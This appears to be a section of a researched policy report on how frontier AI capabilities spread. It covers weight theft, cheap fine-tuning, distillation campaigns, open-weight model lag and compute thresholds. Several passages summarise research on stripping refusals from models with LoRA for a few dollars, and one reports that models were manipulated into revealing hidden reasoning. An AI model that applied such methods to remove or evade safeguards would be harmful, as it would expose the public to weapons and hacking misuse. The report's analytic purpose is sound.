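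The time needed to steal the weights is the size of the file divided by the rate at which data may leave. Limiting that rate works only if the model is much bigger than the output its users need, as Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose the invented model's training cluster runs 35,000 copies at 50 tokens a second. At about 4 bytes per token, the copies write 7 megabytes of text every second. A limit high enough for all this text would let the 1-terabyte file out in about 40 hours. If only 1% of the text had to leave, the limit could be 100 times lower, and the theft would take more than five months.

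So the defense suits a company that keeps a model for its own research much better than one that serves millions of customers. Thiergart and colleagues suggest reducing the output by removing the model's chain of thought from each answer before it leaves the protected area. They also want the weights kept on a network with no outside connections. But their task force is aiming for 2028 or 2029, and OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028.

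The experts RAND interviewed argued heatedly about output limits. Some thought they would be extremely useful and barely affect legitimate work, while others thought they would be ineffective and very disruptive. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) warn in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that thieves can also make the file smaller. A file a tenth of the size takes a tenth of the time to remove, whether a thief compressed it or the developer chose a smaller model.

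### Known cases

By 2024, RAND knew of one case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly. It cites reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024.

techyes' *Anthropic claude mythos breach humiliation*, relaying Bloomberg's reporting, describes a more recent breach in which a group gained access to Claude Mythos, but not its weights, while Anthropic was offering the model only to selected companies. The group guessed the model's online location, using information from a breach at Mercor, a company that makes training data, and access that one member had through contract work. The group could use the model only on machines where Anthropic could cut off its access.

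These cases don't show how often states succeed, because many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the vast majority of the advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public. A thief can also get much of a model's ability without taking the file. In September 2026, US agencies said six Chinese companies had copied abilities from American models by collecting the models' outputs on a large scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

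## How little does it cost to adapt or imitate a finished model?

Adapting a finished model often costs less than a few hundred dollars in computing, and training a smaller model to imitate some of its abilities can cost a few thousand. Neither requires stealing weights, because several companies publish the weights of strong models and most others sell access to their models' answers.

Developers usually adapt a model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a small amount of data to change what it does. To imitate a model, they usually train another one on its outputs, a method called distillation.

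### Why fine-tuning is cheap

The compute needed for fine-tuning follows the same formula as the original training, 6 × N × D, except that D is now the number of new tokens. The table applies this formula to the hypothetical trillion-parameter model, assuming H100s run at 40% of peak speed and cost $2 per chip-hour.

| Training data | Computation | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million new tokens | 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP | 0.4 | $0.83 |
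| 100 million new tokens | 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | 42 | $83 |
| 20 trillion tokens (the original run) | 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 8.3 million | $17 million |

Training on a hundred million tokens, or about 75 million words, takes 1/200,000 of the computation used in the original run. Short runs on rented machines probably use the chips less efficiently, but even at a tenth of the efficiency the cost would stay below $1,000.

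Memory is a bigger obstacle than arithmetic. The standard training method stores several numbers for each weight it changes, typically about 16 bytes in total. Changing every weight in a trillion-parameter model therefore takes 16 terabytes, the memory of 200 H100s, while running the model takes only 16 H100s.

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, avoids most of this by leaving the original weights alone and training a small set of additional ones. A model's weights are arranged in large tables. For a table with 8,000 rows and 8,000 columns, LoRA might learn one table of 8,000 by 16 and another of 16 by 8,000, and add their product to the original. That means training 256,000 numbers instead of 64 million, or 0.4% as many. LoRA also saves about a third of the arithmetic, because it doesn't compute a change for each original weight. Anyone with enough hardware to run a model therefore has nearly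 enough to fine-tune it.

### Removing refusals

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but fine-tuning can undo this training with little harm to the models' other abilities. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, used one GPU and less than $200 to cut the refusal rate of a 70-billion-parameter Meta model to about 1% on two sets of harmful requests. The model kept its performance on two tests of general ability.

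The price soon fell much further. *Badllama 3* (2024) describes removing the safety training of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 in 45 minutes for under $2.50. According to the paper, this kind of work took hundreds of GPU-hours in 2022 and tens in 2023. Only one person has to do it, because the changes fit in a file of less than 100 megabytes that others can add to their own copies of the model.

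Larger and newer models are no harder to change. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with about 120 billion parameters, its researchers tried to make it as dangerous as they could. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that extra training brought refusals of unsafe requests close to zero without lowering scores on general tests such as GPQA. They add that people had already published "uncensored" versions of many other open-weight models, so a typical user with bad intentions doesn't need to fine-tune anything.

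Safety training can also be cheap to undo in some closed models. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment that used OpenAI's commercial fine-tuning service to compromise the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten examples, for less than $0.20. The paper argues that restricting open-weight models therefore leaves the underlying problem in place. This is true, but a company that sells fine-tuning can inspect the training data, test the resulting model and close the account, whereas no one can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says safeguards are much easier to remove from open-weight models, and warns that attackers may also study these models to find flaws in similar closed ones.

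### Can fine-tuning add a dangerous ability?

A model that refuses to answer a question may still have the ability to answer it. Removing the refusal through fine-tuning unlocks that existing ability, which is much easier than training the model to have a new one. A 2023 paper by Jain and colleagues found that fine-tuning rarely changes a model's underlying abilities and usually just adds a thin "wrapper" over them.

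OpenAI's study of gpt-oss is the most thorough public test of how much a capable attacker could add to a finished model's abilities. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who had expertise, specialized data and millions of dollars for computing, but who couldn't build such a model from scratch. They used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning methods to make the model better at hacking and, with access to a web browser, at biology.

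The results in biology were uneven. On one test with long written answers, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version beat human experts. Much of that gain must have come from removing the refusals, which gave access to knowledge already in the model. The fine-tuned model still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, although Wallace and colleagues had made training data specifically for this weakness. Taking the most common of many answers to each question didn't help either.

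Overall, the fine-tuned model did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model, in both biology and hacking. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. On four other biology tests, run with the nonprofit SecureBio, the two models were about equal on average. The fine-tuned model was generally somewhat better at biology than other open-weight models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2, but the researchers hadn't fine-tuned those models, so the comparison probably exaggerates its lead.

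According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that even the fine-tuned model didn't reach OpenAI's "High" risk level, which in biology means meaningfully helping novices create a known threat. OpenAI then published the weights.

This is good evidence that in August 2025 a few million dollars couldn't turn gpt-oss into a much more dangerous model. It is weaker evidence about other models. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively by reinforcement learning, so it had less room to improve than a less finished model might. A model that starts with stronger abilities also needs less improvement to become dangerous. Few developers seem to run such tests. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), there is no other leading open-weight model whose developer is known to have reported one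 before release.

### Leaving dangerous material out of training

If fine-tuning mainly releases what a model already knows, a developer could try to keep the model from learning dangerous information in the first place. OpenAI made a mild attempt with gpt-oss, roughly halving the amount of text from several biology datasets. This seems to have had little effect, since gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability that OpenAI trained without this reduction.

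O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, removed far more. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens. The strictest version of their filter discarded every document containing at least two terms from a list related to biological threats, or 8 to 9% of all documents. In the last stage of training, a gentler version used a small AI model to identify and keep harmless documents that the list had flagged. Filtering added less than 1% to the cost of training.

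O'Brien and colleagues measured the effect of filtering with multiple-choice questions about biology that are related to weapons work but not dangerous in themselves. The filtered models did poorly on these questions but as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects. They then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge by fine-tuning. The models resisted up to 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens of relevant text, over ten times as much as models protected by methods that developers apply after training.

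Even so, the protection is cheap to attack. Training a model of this size on 300 million tokens takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which is nine hours on one H100, or $17. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* says of such defenses in general that thousands of training steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. Finding the text could be harder than paying for the chips, since 300 million tokens is as much text as 2,000 long books.

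The filtered models could also use dangerous information supplied to them, for example through a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues found that a second defense, which disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful material, helped against this, but none of their defenses withstood an attacker who combined fine-tuning with supplied documents. This weakness matters more for leading models than for small ones, because a model that is good at searching and reading needs to remember less.

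*TamperBench* (2026), which applies a common set of nine attacks to 21 open-weight models, reports that the inventors of defenses often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of attack steps. When other researchers attack the same defenses, the best ones last several hundred.

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) challenges the *Deep Ignorance* result by showing that rewriting an unfiltered model's weights in a different form can make it look just as resistant as a filtered one, even though it was trained on all the dangerous text. As a toy example, suppose a model's answer depends on one number w, stored as w = c × θ, and training adjusts θ. Each training step then moves w by an amount proportional to c². If c is 0.1 instead of 1, the model gives the same answers before fine-tuning, but fine-tuning changes w only a hundredth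 as fast. An attacker could cancel this effect by taking steps 100 times as large.

Slow relearning is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks the knowledge. The paper concludes that filtering may add little or no resistance to fine-tuning. Filtering could still be worthwhile, because the filtered models had less of the knowledge when their developers finished them, and some people who download a model won't try to change it.

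### Learning from another model's answers

Distillation can copy an ability from a model without access to its weights. A strong model, called the teacher, answers many questions, and a weaker model, the student, learns to predict those answers. Distillation originally meant matching the probabilities that the teacher assigned to each possible next token. As Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains, companies that sell access to their models don't reveal those probabilities, so imitators train on the text instead. The teacher's chain of thought is especially useful because it shows how to reach an answer, so many developers hide it.

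In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published its reasoning model R1 and six smaller models trained on R1's output. It made four of the smaller models from Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5 family and two from Meta's Llama 3 family. The scores below for R1 and the four Qwen-based models come from Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). AIME is a mathematics competition for American high school students, and MATH is a collection of competition problems.

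| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 32-billion-parameter student came within ten points of R1 on every test. It needs about as much arithmetic per token as R1, but far less memory. The student fits on a single chip, while R1's 671 billion total parameters, stored at 8 bits each, are too many for a server with eight H100 chips.

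Epoch AI estimates that this kind of distillation needs around 4 billion tokens of data. Training the 32-billion-parameter student on them once takes about 530 chip-hours. Generating the text with R1 takes another 800 or so, assuming that the chips are a quarter as efficient as in training. At $2 an hour, the total is less than $3,000. Training V3, the model from which DeepSeek made R1, took 2.8 million chip-hours, or $5.6 million at the same rate. An outsider who had to buy the text at $50 per million tokens, the price of Anthropic's Fable 5.1, would pay $200,000.

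These figures leave out pre-training, the most expensive part of building the student model. Alibaba had already paid to pre-train Qwen2.5, and distillation changed how the model used what it had learned. An imitator with no open-weight model to start from would have to do its own pre-training.

### What the student loses

Small student models lose the most ability. The 1.5-billion-parameter model still solved 84% of the MATH problems, but only 29% of the harder AIME problems. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundredth of its teacher's size could match it across a broad range of abilities. Students also tend to retain fewer facts.

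It is hard to estimate how much compute distillation saves a developer who wants a good general model. On MATH, distilling from R1 improved scores as much as several orders of magnitude more pre-training compute would have, but on GPQA Diamond the gain was equivalent to only a few times more compute. Epoch AI also looked at Olmo 3, an open model that beat others of its size with a sixth of the training tokens. Distillation was only one of the methods behind that result, so it probably accounted for only part of the saving. Epoch tentatively guesses that distillation reduces the compute needed for a broad set of abilities several-fold, but less than tenfold.

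A fivefold saving would cut the cost of the invented model's final training run from $17 million to $3.4 million, which is still a project for a company. Someone who wants only one narrow ability can save much more.

In April 2026 a White House memo said that models made by unauthorized distillation don't match the full performance of the original. Lebovic (2026) replied in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* that this was no longer always true, citing the hacking ability of the Chinese model GLM 5.1. A student model can outperform the teacher it learned from if the student's developer adds good training of its own. Interconnects points out that Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet, which had learned from the larger Opus, was for a time the company's best model. But some teachers' outputs unexpectedly make a student worse.

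### The accusations of 2026

American developers forbid customers to use their models' outputs to train competing models. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 23, 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of breaking this rule through more than 16 million exchanges with Claude from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected almost half its requests to that model within 24 hours.

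In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of a larger campaign. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), from September, extends the accusations to seven developers and gives counts for five of them:

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million |
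| Z.ai (Zhipu) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 |

The other two are MiniMax and SenseTime. Anthropic says MiniMax ran a reseller through a shell company and SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude.

Not all these exchanges became training data. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their own customers' questions to Claude and returned its answers as if they came from their own models. Alibaba and Z.ai also used Claude for engineering work. But the counts don't include conversations that developers bought from resellers.

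OpenAI made a similar accusation on September 30 in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*. It said that since early July somebody had been manipulating its models into revealing their hidden reasoning, without breaking its encryption or entering its databases. CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) reports that OpenAI linked part of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot but offered no hard evidence.

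The three companies accused in February had not responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. Alibaba also had not answered a request for comment in June, according to *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The article quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at SenseTime, as calling the accusation an attempt to "kick away the ladder".

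In September, after American security agencies had named six companies, China's Ministry of Commerce called the allegations groundless and distillation a neutral technique that developers use everywhere, including in the United States (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). In July the ministry had said that many American companies distilled Chinese models. These statements answer the charge that distillation is wrong in itself, but don't address the alleged fake accounts and stolen payment cards.

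Outsiders can't check most of the evidence. Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from internet addresses, account data and, in some of the February cases, information from other firms. But it competes with these companies and supports limits on selling chips to China, so it has reasons to emphasize the problem. When American officials accused Moonshot over its Kimi K3 model in July, researchers objected that there was no evidence (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). Anthropic published its detailed account of Moonshot's methods two months later.

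### How much of China's progress does distillation explain?

Anthropic wrote in February that the Chinese developers' rapid advances depend "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models. Independent writers mostly think distillation helped but wasn't decisive.

Nathan Lambert, who helped build Olmo 3 and writes the newsletter Interconnects, estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax would have collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. A similar dataset for Olmo 3 had 20 billion. Lambert thought Moonshot's and MiniMax's data could noticeably improve a model, but considered DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible. The best models also need large-scale reinforcement learning on their own attempts, which a teacher model can't supply, so the student model's developer still has to pay for the chips.

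*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) agrees that a teacher model's output gives a student model a good start at reasoning, but disputes that Chinese progress would slow substantially without it. The researcher Kyle Chan told a congressional committee in April that there is a limit to how much distillation can improve a model, and that Chinese developers' published research contains real innovations. Epoch AI notes that MiniMax and Z.ai still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, which they wouldn't need to do if copying had replaced research.

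As a rough comparison, ByteDance's founder reportedly banned the distillation of rivals' models in 2023 and accepted slower progress as a result, according to Stan (2026), in *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*. If that is right, a large company can stay competitive without distilling its rivals' models, but it progresses more slowly.

All the independent estimates of distillation's effect came before September, when the reported number of exchanges grew about twelvefold. At Lambert's rate, Alibaba's exchanges alone would contain 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens, and in two weeks in July DeepSeek produced 80 times as many exchanges as Anthropic had reported in February. Distillation may therefore have contributed more to the latest Chinese models than to earlier ones. Lambert's point about reinforcement learning still holds, however much text a developer collects.

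### Do dangerous abilities carry over?

The proliferation risk depends largely on whether a student model picks up dangerous abilities along with the useful ones. Anthropic says its own research shows that a student learning to reason from a leading model can become more capable in biology or hacking, even if the exchanges hardly mention those subjects. Anthropic gives no figures, but the claim is plausible because better general reasoning helps with almost any technical task.

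The teacher's refusals don't carry over to the student in the same way. This matters when a company offers the student as an online service, but much less when it publishes the weights, because a few dollars of fine-tuning could have removed the refusals anyway.

Developers can make distillation harder by hiding their models' reasoning, checking customers' identities and refusing dangerous requests. According to Anthropic, Z.ai tried to collect answers about hacking from Fable, gave up because of Fable's safeguards, and switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distill Mythos 5, which the general public can't use. Keeping a model private is the surest defense, but it means giving up most of the sales that pay for training, and Lambert doubts that any leading developer will soon stop selling access.

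## How soon can weaker actors match an ability, and how much can they use it?

At the start of December 2026, the best downloadable model was about three months behind the best model the public could pay to use. For hacking ability, the gap was six to seven months. So when a leading developer develops a new ability, anyone who can rent a few servers will probably have it within a year. But the developer has tens of thousands of times as many chips, so it can use the ability on a far larger scale. A short lag is most dangerous when an attacker needs only a few good answers.

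### The access effect and the performance effect

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) explains why abilities spread even if nobody steals, imitates or publishes a model. The explanation starts from compute investment efficiency, which is how good a model a developer gets for the money it spends on training compute. Efficiency improves when chips do more operations per dollar and when better algorithms need fewer operations. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021.

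Better efficiency lets more actors afford a given level of performance, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. It also lets every actor train a better model for the same money, which they call the performance effect.

If the cost of a given performance falls fourfold a year, an actor's budget determines how long it must wait to match the leader's current model. The wait in years is the logarithm of the ratio of the leader's budget to the actor's, divided by the logarithm of 4. A fourfold annual fall is slightly faster than the rate implied by figures that Pilz and colleagues cite for image classifiers, where chips do twice as much per dollar every two years and algorithms need half as many operations every nine months.

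| Actor | Training budget | Wait to match the leader's current model |
|---|---|---|
| Leading developer | $1 billion | none |
| Smaller company | $10 million | 3.3 years |
| Research group | $100,000 | 6.6 years |
| Individual | $1,000 | 10 years |

By the time the smaller company catches up with that model, the leader can spend $1 billion to train a model that would have cost $100 billion at the start. The leader is still ahead and is the first to reach any new abilities the better model has.

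Pilz and colleagues conclude that the developers with the largest budgets will usually be the first to reach dangerous abilities too. But those developers may not be the first to notice the abilities, because testing can miss one that users discover after release. Some specialized models also take very little compute to train. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10²⁰ FLOP, a thousandth of what GPT-3 took. One H100 running at 40% of its peak speed could do that much computation in three days, for about $140. Pilz and colleagues warn that similar tools could help people design biological weapons.

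The model makes three simplifying assumptions: budgets stay constant, everyone benefits equally from better chips and algorithms, and actors can use only the models they train themselves. The first two make the leader's advantage look too small, because leading developers have increased their spending faster than others and keep some of their advances secret. According to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), investment in the largest training run has grown about threefold a year. At that rate, the company with $10 million would need to wait about nine and a half months longer to match each year's leading model than to match the previous year's.

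The third assumption matters more and has the opposite effect. An individual would need ten years before they could train the leader's model, but can run an equally good one as soon as any developer publishes its weights. Pilz and colleagues acknowledge that publication spreads an ability completely and irreversibly. In practice, then, weak actors mostly get an ability when the strongest developer willing to publish weights releases a model that has it.

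### How far behind are open-weight models?

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked up when a publicly available closed model first matched each open-weight model's score on an index designed for comparisons over time. On December 3, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337 points. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323, which Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

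The lag grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better open-weight model. It was 71 days when Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 days for DeepSeek-R1, 95 days for Kimi K3, and 64 days when Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4. These releases show no steady trend.

Other researchers have used different tests. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) uses Epoch AI's general index of ability, and *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) uses a version of it for hacking. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own hacking tests, which included 70 short tasks and a set of simulated networks for the models to attack. CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI models, assessed GLM-5.2,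 which Z.ai released in June 2026. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on public benchmarks with results on private ones, whose questions developers can't see.

| Source | What it measured | Open-weight models | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | general ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 |
| Edwards and Emberson | general ability | the best since January 2026 | 4 on average |
| CAISI | general ability | GLM-5.2 | 6 |
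| CAISI | hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| AISI | hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 |
| Lee and Barry | hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | public benchmarks | various | 4 to 6 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | private benchmarks | various | 8 to 10 |

The difference between scores on public and private benchmarks suggests that some open-weight models do better on familiar tests than on new work. Open-weight models also lag further behind closed ones on long tasks. On AISI's short tasks, GLM-5.2 did as well as closed models released four months before it. On a simulated attack with 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI considers the simulation result weaker evidence because it has few such simulations.

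The choice of tests can matter even more than their length. SemiAnalysis averaged scores on four tests and concluded that open-weight models didn't catch up with GPT-3.5 Turbo until Llama 3.1 405B came out in July 2024. GPT-3.5 Turbo was more than a year old by then, yet Raschka puts the same Llama model only 71 days behind.

Developers can also hold back one ability when they publish a model. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot deliberately reduced the skill of the model of that name at writing exploits, programs that take advantage of security flaws. Such a model may be further behind in hacking than in general ability.

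All these figures compare open-weight models with closed models that developers have released or let outsiders test. As Raschka notes, developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the lag behind the best models in existence is probably longer.

A lag of a few months can also mean a large difference in ability. If the length of tasks that leading models can complete keeps doubling every 3.6 months, a model three months behind can do tasks a little over half as long as the leader's, and one six and a half months behind can do tasks less than a third as long.

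### On a single machine

The three-month lag applies only to people who can run the largest open-weight models. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 3 trillion parameters (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). At 4 bits each, these take up 1.5 terabytes, which requires at least three eight-chip H100 servers. Renting three would cost about $81 an hour at the short-term price of $3.39 per chip-hour.

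Someone with one gaming computer has to wait longer, until a much smaller model can match the ability. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models that fit on a single graphics card costing less than $2,500 matched the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. Epoch cautioned that the lag in real use might be somewhat longer, because developers tune small models for particular benchmarks more often than large ones.

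A 2026 forecast suggests a longer wait. In a talk summarized by AI Engineer (2026), Ahmad Osman predicted that a card with 32 gigabytes of memory would run a model as capable as GLM-5.2 in late 2027, and called the estimate conservative. Closed models had reached GLM-5.2's level in hacking between November 2025 and February 2026, so a home computer would be about two years behind if Osman is right. Epoch's estimate came from general tests such as GPQA Diamond, but Z.ai built GLM-5.2 for long tasks, and the ability to do those is probably harder to fit into a small model.

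### A few answers or many hours

Once an attacker has a model, the number of chips limits how much the attacker can do with it. The next table assumes 15 human-equivalent workers per H100-equivalent, as in the estimate for GPT-5, with each doing eight hours of work a day. It also assumes that the work divides evenly among copies of the model. Long tasks would take several times as long as the table shows.

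| Work needed | On 24 H100s | On all of OpenAI's hardware at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 hours | 50 minutes | under a second |
| 1 million hours | about a year | 7 minutes |
| 1 billion hours | about 950 years | 5 days |

A hundred hours of a model's running time might be enough for advice on planning one attack. A million hours would allow an hour of personal conversation with each of a million people, for fraud or propaganda. A government that wanted to give each of 80 million citizens an hour of attention a month would need almost a billion hours a year. Small groups with an open-weight model could run it long enough to get the attack advice, but they couldn't run it for a billion hours, however good the model is.

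Some harms, such as a contagious pathogen or a self-copying program, keep spreading without any more work from the model. In these cases, an attacker with 24 chips can do as much damage as one with a million, if the model's first answers are good enough. Most of the protection against such attacks has to come from what defenders do before weaker actors get the ability.

### Can defenders use the lead?

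Pilz and colleagues suggest that leading developers could use their better models to protect everyone else, for example by offering tools that automatically detect and respond to cyberattacks. Even if the leader's model is no better than the attackers', its developer can run more copies, or faster ones, because it has much more hardware. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Criminal groups have far less than either country.

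Defenders could also use the copies to look for security flaws, and having more copies could help them find flaws before attackers do. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, attackers and defenders find them at random, and defenders immediately fix whatever they find. If defenders search R times as fast as attackers, attackers will find about 100 / (R + 1) of the flaws first. That is nine flaws if defenders are ten times as fast, and most likely none if they are a thousand times as fast. A head start of several months helps even more, because defenders can remove the easiest flaws before attackers have a model that can find them. AISI describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare.

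Defenders can't fix everything immediately, and publishing a fix can help attackers. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Firefox, a browser with over 200 million users. Firefox's developers publish the code that repairs a flaw before the update reaches users, so anyone can study the repair to work out what was wrong. GLM-5.3 turned such repairs into working exploits for six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each. Visiting a website was enough to let the attacker copy files from the user's computer.

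Running more copies of the defenders' models wouldn't solve this problem. If those models find flaws faster, developers publish more repairs, which give attackers more information about how to attack systems that haven't been updated. The remedy is to deliver updates sooner, which depends on how companies test and distribute software.

Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, points out that an attacker who has the Firefox exploit must still set up a website that uses it. AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders, so its results probably understate how hard real attacks are. But computing costs are hardly an obstacle. One full attempt at a simulated attack cost AISI about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices.

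Fall 2026 provided some evidence of what happens when powerful hacking models become widely available. Lambert had argued that releasing the weights of Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April would have been more or less fine, because Z.ai had released the weights of the equally capable GLM-5.3 and there was little public sign of harm more than a month later. Then a wave of critical flaws in widely used software was disclosed in what became known as "Black October". At the end of the month, Lambert still largely defended the argument but was nervous about it, and thought "fine" might be the wrong word for an expensive and turbulent period. Security responders were under strain, but they were still finding and repairing flaws.

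This outcome doesn't show that releasing the weights in April would have been safe. Defenders had several months to prepare between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of GLM-5.3, and the damage in October might have been worse without that time. A few weeks without a disaster also don't show that one won't happen later. In June, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) called on organizations to prepare for faster attacks. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, takes this to mean that the agencies no longer think anyone can keep malicious actors from getting these abilities.

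### Why biology is harder to defend

Extra copies help less against a biological attack. Pilz and colleagues note that even a very capable protein model may not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one. If it did, doctors would still have to test the cure and factories would have to produce it. Running more copies would not speed up either step very much.

A better model may also give defenders little advantage. Pilz and colleagues expect followers to catch up with the leader at a "performance ceiling", the point where further improvements stop being useful. If a model already gives complete and correct instructions for making a known pathogen, an attacker gains almost nothing from a better one.

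The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes a 2026 evaluation by the nonprofit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in biology and hacking. It refused none of the biology tasks, which could help with either medicine or weapons. The same year, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did. Refusals matter less for an open-weight model, since fine-tuning can remove them for a few dollars.

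But a model's answers don't show whether a beginner could use them to make a weapon, because the beginner would also need materials, equipment and practical skill. Pilz and colleagues therefore recommend controls on laboratory equipment and checks on orders for synthetic DNA. These can stop attackers whichever model they have, and governments can introduce them before the models spread.

### Rules based on training compute

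Several laws use training compute to determine which models need extra oversight. The EU's AI Act imposes additional duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. California's law uses a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP and also takes the developer's revenue into account. The hypothetical trillion-parameter model, whose final training run cost about $17 million, is just above the EU threshold.

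Many models will soon be far above it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) projected the total computing power available for AI and assumed that developers would keep dividing it between large and small models as they did from 2017 to 2023.

| Training compute | Models in April 2025 | Median forecast for the end of 2028 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10²⁵ FLOP | about 30 | 165 | 103–306 |
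| Above 10²⁶ FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45–148 |

The following month, Epoch AI similarly forecast about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030, with a plausible range of 61 to 528 for 2030. Kumar and Manning caution that the EU's rules won't apply to all the models in their count, since some developers won't offer theirs in Europe. But the rules may also apply to companies that modify somebody else's model.

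A regulator could keep the number of models it has to check manageable by using a compute threshold that rises over time. Kumar and Manning estimate that only 14 to 16 models a year would be within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. But dangerous abilities would quickly fall below such a threshold. Suppose the largest run grows 4.6-fold a year, as in Epoch's median forecast, and better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability threefold a year. An ability that at first takes the world's largest training run would fall below the rising threshold in less than eleven months. If that first run used as much compute as Grok 4's, the same ability would stay above the EU's fixed threshold for three and a half years, but regulators would have many more models to check.

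Developers can also improve a model greatly without pre-training a new one. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that Z.ai says it made GLM-5.3 from the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training". A rule that counted only pre-training would treat the two models as the same, although GLM-5.3 became the best open-weight model for hacking.

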